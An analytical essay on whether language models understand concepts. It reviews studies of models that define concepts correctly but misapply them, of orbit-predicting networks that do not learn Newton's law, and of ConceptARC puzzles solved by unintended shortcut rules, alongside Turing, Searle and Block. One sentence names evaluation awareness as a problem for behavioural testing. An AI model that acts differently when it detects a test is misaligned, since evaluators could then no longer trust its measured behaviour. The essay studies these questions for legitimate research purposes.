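A keystone set leaves an examiner with only one interpretation, much as Goldman and Kearns's teaching set leaves a learner with only one rule. Both depend on which alternative interpretations or rules are being considered. Keystones designed for people are valid for models if models can misunderstand a concept only in the ways people do, but nobody has a list of the ways models can misunderstand one. The sample-size calculation for examinations doesn't solve this problem, because it covers only further questions drawn in the same way.

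### Definitions without use

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. Each model defined each concept, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. The models then had to use the concepts in three kinds of task:

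- In classification, the model decided whether something was a true instance of the concept. The material included poems from competitions held after the models' training data ended, games written by economics students, and Reddit posts that behavioural scientists had labelled.
- In generation, the model produced an instance that met certain conditions, such as a game in which one particular player has a strictly dominant strategy.
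- In editing, the model changed an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one. It might have to supply the missing part of a haiku.

The table shows how often models gave wrong answers about concepts they had defined correctly. The published classification rates are twice as high because the researchers scaled them so that guessing would score 1.

| Task | All seven models | Best model | Worst model |
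|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 28% | 24% | 33% |
| Generation | 40% | 23% | 62% |
| Editing | 40% | 29% | 52% |

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the words didn't rhyme. To see how common such contradictions are, the researchers had each model write an instance or a non-instance of a concept, then classify it in a separate query. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases and o3-mini in under 2%.

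A model that was consistent on this test could still be inconsistent on another. In an automated test, each model wrote new questions related to one it had answered correctly, answered them, and graded its answers. It also graded answers it had deliberately made slightly wrong. The grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time on average, and 33% for o3-mini. Mancoridis and colleagues call their result a lower bound because every mismatch means that either the answer or the grade was wrong, but the test misses wrong answers that the model marks as correct. Their published figure is 0.62, again because of the scaling, and doesn't mean that 62% of answers had mismatched grades.

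The study's main weakness is that it didn't measure how often people who define a concept correctly fail the same tasks. Under the formal definition, a single wrong answer is enough for f to differ from f\*, but a person who knows exactly what a haiku is can still miscount syllables. The researchers give examples of errors that nobody with the concept would make, but the claim that models misunderstand differently from people depends on the human failure rate.

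A definition may also be too easy a keystone, because a model may have read it many times. The researchers simulated a stricter exam, in which a model had to define the concept and classify several examples correctly before they tested it on ten more. This brought only modest improvement. But ten right answers in a row is a high standard, since a model that is right 90% of the time would get all ten right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

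Some failures may have little to do with the concept. Language models process tokens rather than sounds, which makes rhymes and syllables harder for them than for people who can hear. The models tested also date from 2024 and early 2025, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The argument about keystones doesn't depend on these rates, and it applies to any developer who accepts a fluent definition as proof that a lesson worked.

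### Predicting orbits without the law

Two of the same researchers also worked on a test that doesn't require the model to define anything. In the seventeenth century, Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which allowed him to predict their positions very accurately. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also covers many other kinds of motion. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns a more general law like Newton's.

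Researchers trained a network with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. Each training sequence listed the positions of a sun and up to ten planets at regular time intervals, and the network learned to predict the next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems outside its training data.

The researchers then fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force on a planet instead. By Newton's law, this force is

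F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For the planets of our own solar system, the network received the true force at 1% of the points and had to fill in the rest. Its answers were poor.

In a larger version with thousands of simulated systems, the researchers applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to the network's answers. They ran it on five samples and got five different formulas, none of which made physical sense. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not include distance. As a control, they gave a very simple learning method the true masses, positions and velocities along with the same examples. It predicted the forces well, and symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from its answers in all five samples.

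Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network hadn't learned Newtonian mechanics. A learner shows what it has learned by how it extends a few examples to new cases. If the network had organised orbits by mass, position and velocity, it would then have learned force easily, as the control did.

Their further claim, that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample, is less convincing. The same fine-tuned network produced the answers in all five samples, so there was only one function to describe. If the answers follow no short formula, a program that searches for short formulas can easily return a different one for each sample. The poor predictions and the success of the control are better evidence than the five strange laws.

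#### Boards that allow the same moves

Vafa and colleagues also have a more general test, which doesn't depend on any particular law. Suppose every input puts the world in some state, as a sequence of moves in the board game Othello leads to a particular board. The researchers invent many small tasks whose answers depend only on the state, fine-tune the network on each one, and compare its answers to pairs of new inputs:

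R = how often two inputs with the same state get the same answer

D = how often two inputs with different states get different answers

They scale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network that gives the same answer to everything would score perfectly on R but fail on D, so both are necessary.

An Othello network of the same type as the orbit network chose legal moves 99.9% of the time but scored only 0.70 on R and 0.62 on D. It was more likely to confuse two boards if they allowed the same next moves. This makes sense, because a network that only has to predict moves can ignore differences between boards that don't affect which moves are legal.

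The network had still learned something about the board. After further training, it was 96% accurate at identifying which player had more pieces, compared with 75% for a network trained on that task from scratch.

#### Language models that know the law

The orbit network had not been trained on physics texts, so Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three language models that surely had been: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, gave the size of the force at ten of them, and asked for the rest. Most of the answers were poor. The masses don't change within one system, so a model that applied Newton's law could have worked out the only unknown constant from a single example.

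However, the prompt called the numbers "outcomes" and never mentioned force. The test therefore measures whether a model thinks of the law without being told that it applies, which is harder than using it when asked. This is also closer to what developers need from a lesson on honesty, because in real situations no one names the relevant principle for the model.

#### Replies to the orbit experiment

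*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that the network contained the right physics until the fine-tuning used in the test destroyed it. Its experiment repeats the solar-system test and adds a probe that leaves the network unchanged. For Jupiter, the fine-tuned network's forces had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true ones, as if the sun pushed the planet away, while the probe's correlation was above 0.85. The probe had difficulty with Venus and Uranus.

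That's possible, but a good probe result proves less here than it seems to. If the sun is at the origin and the planet at (x, y), the force on the planet is

−G × m₁ × m₂ × (x, y) / r³

On a nearly circular orbit, r hardly changes, so the force is almost exactly proportional to the position. A probe could therefore do well for most planets by reading off the planet's position, which any network that predicts orbits has to represent.

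Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the network started with no information about which bins were close together. Even after training, the best linear estimate of the coordinates from the network's token representations captured only about 86% of the coordinates' variation. A network that represents positions this imprecisely can't accurately calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

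Liu and colleagues gave small networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training to make them more robust. They then varied how many past positions the network could see. Newton's laws need only two, because over a short interval Δt

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration

and the acceleration follows from the force. With a hundred positions, a network can fit an ellipse through them and continue the curve. The table shows how much of the variation in each quantity a linear probe could recover from the activations.

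| Quantity | Network sees 2 positions | Network sees 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 99.9% | about 90% |
| Shape of the ellipse | about 90% | 99.8% |

The same kind of data therefore led one network towards Newton's approach and the other towards Kepler's. As with addition and quus, the data fitted both approaches, and the network's design determined which one it moved towards. The network with the longer memory, which fits ellipses, predicted positions more accurately, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have picked it.

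This explains much of the original failure, but the problem was easier than in the original experiment. The sun had the same mass in every simulation, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. In the original experiment, the sun's mass varied, and two positions wouldn't have been enough to work it out. The evidence that the network represents Newtonian forces also comes from linear probes. A network can represent a force without being able to use it in a new task, and the original test measured whether it could use it.

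### Right answers from unintended rules

Puzzles are a more direct way to find out which rule a model is using, because a tester can ask for the rule and the answer together. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* with ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid.

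The researchers tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models received each grid as rows of digits, with an arbitrary digit for each colour. The researchers compared the models' rules with rules written by people in an earlier study, who saw the puzzles as pictures. The researchers labelled each rule by hand as intended if it captured the concept behind the puzzle, unintended if it fit the examples in some other way, or incorrect if it didn't fit the examples.

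One puzzle requires removing the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. This worked on the examples because of a coincidence in the numbering. In another puzzle, Claude had to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping ones. It chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. That rule gives the right answer on every test grid the benchmark has for this puzzle, so nobody could have detected the mistaken rule from the scores.

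The table covers only puzzles that the solver got right.

| Solver | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

More than a quarter of the right answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% for people. The unclear human rules in the last column make this comparison less certain. If all of them were unintended or incorrect, the figure for people would be 26%, almost the same as for o3. That is unlikely, and the figure is 9% if the unclear rules are left out, but better human data could narrow the gap.

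People who saw pictures also had no colour numbers to misuse. Beger and colleagues reply that they are disputing the claim that success on such puzzles shows humanlike abstraction, and that developers have based this claim on the version with digits. This reply seems right regardless of how hard the puzzles are for models, because a model that solved every puzzle in the set could still be using the colour numbers.

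The stated rules seem to be fairly reliable evidence. The researchers found that the rule matched the grid the model produced in more than 90% of cases. However, a match doesn't prove that the model used the rule to produce the grid, because different rules can lead to the same right answer.

#### Changing what the shortcut depends on

A tester who suspects a shortcut can remove whatever it relies on. In a preliminary experiment, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits in ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which inspired ConceptARC, with symbols such as "&" and "@", leaving the puzzles otherwise unchanged. GPT-5.2's accuracy was 77% and 81% in two runs with digits, but 63% and 67% with symbols. The researchers believe the model has become too used to the digits. Grids of punctuation might also be harder for it to read. Keeping the digits but shuffling which colour each one stands for would help separate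 these explanations.

Another option is to use more test grids for each rule. For *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues wrote a program that generated 1,600 such puzzles, each with ten test grids instead of three. The most accurate openly available model they tested solved 63% of the grids, but every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

If a model either had the right rule or lacked it completely, 63% accuracy would mean scoring ten out of ten on 63% of the puzzles. If its errors fell at random, it would score ten out of ten on only about 1% of them. The actual result lies in between, as we would expect if models often find rules that work on some grids and fail on others, though careless mistakes would have a similar effect.

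Mondorf and colleagues also found that the models' activations for the puzzles clustered by what happens to the objects, such as recolouring or moving them, rather than by the intended concept. A person who sorted the puzzles by concept agreed with the designers 97% of the time. The models may still represent "inside" and "outside", since clusters show only the largest differences between activations. But the similarities most obvious to a person are apparently not the most prominent ones in the network.

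#### A right rule with a wrong answer

When the models saw the puzzles as pictures, they gave the intended rule more often than the right answer. For o3 the figures were 40% and 29%, and for Gemini 23.5% and 6%. Beger and colleagues conclude that in this setting, accuracy underestimates what the models can do.

Mancoridis and colleagues saw the same pattern, a correct rule followed by a failure to apply it, and called it an illusion of understanding. The two conclusions are compatible because the rules come from different places. A model may have memorised the definition of a haiku, but it can't have memorised the rule of a puzzle that wasn't in its training data. The failures with pictures may also have another cause, since o3 made visible mistakes in reading or drawing the grid in about half of all the picture puzzles that the researchers could assess, and Gemini did in about three quarters.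 Before a tester decides that a model has only memorised a rule's wording, it's worth checking whether something else prevented the model from applying the rule.

### What would count as understanding

All three projects treat understanding as something that shows in behaviour if the questions are good enough. Turing held a similar view. In his 1950 paper, he compared his imitation game to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a pupil really understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks a machine whether a "spring day" would have done as well as a summer's day in a line of its sonnet, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan.

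On this behavioural view, a model passes if it keeps answering well under long and varied questioning. The questions should require the model to use the concept as well as define it, and should include cases where the likely misreadings would lead to different answers. Slocum and colleagues' tests of belief depth mostly follow this pattern. Evaluation awareness is a problem for this view.

The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that no amount of correct behaviour is enough to show understanding. He imagined himself in a room with an English rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. A computer running a program also only manipulates symbols by rules, so Searle concluded that it understands nothing either. Critics replied that the room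 as a whole might understand. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head, and he would still not understand any Chinese.

Searle would not accept that anyone could prove a program understands, even by inspecting its internals, because he thought that a program simulating every neuron of a Chinese speaker would still lack whatever in brains produces understanding. His objection matters less to a developer than one might expect. A developer who agrees with him still has to find out which rulebook a model has, because a Chinese room with the wrong rulebook gives different answers from one with the right rulebook.

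Ned Block's 1981 objection is more useful for that purpose. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length and replies by looking up the next line. It would pass Turing's test within that length, but all the intelligence would belong to the people who wrote the conversations. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it.

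Nobody could build this machine, because even with only ten sensible replies at each of a hundred turns, it would need to store 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. This doesn't refute Block, whose point was about what intelligence is, but it makes success on enough new cases good evidence against a lookup table. A memorised definition is a stored answer like those in Block's machine, but a judgement about a poem written after the training data ended can't be. Block could accept correct behaviour as evidence of intelligence if there were also evidence that the system works out its answers in a suitable way.

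That evidence now exists in part, because researchers can study the inside of a network. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that such findings make it increasingly hard to maintain that language models merely imitate patterns in text. They add that interpreting the findings requires a theory of understanding, and they propose one with several tiers instead of a yes-or-no answer. Their criterion is internal organisation that unifies many cases. They also note that networks differ from human thought in using several dissimilar mechanisms in parallel.

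If that is right, a model might use the intended rule alongside a few shortcuts, and so pass a test to a degree rather than simply pass or fail. Beckmann and Queloz would presumably rank a network in which one mechanism connects planets, comets and falling stones above one with a separate trick for each, even if both gave the same answers.

This view suits a teacher best, since it allows for partial success and gives researchers something to look for. Finding Newton's force with a probe would be some evidence, but the evidence would be much stronger if changing that quantity inside the network also changed where it predicted the planet would go.
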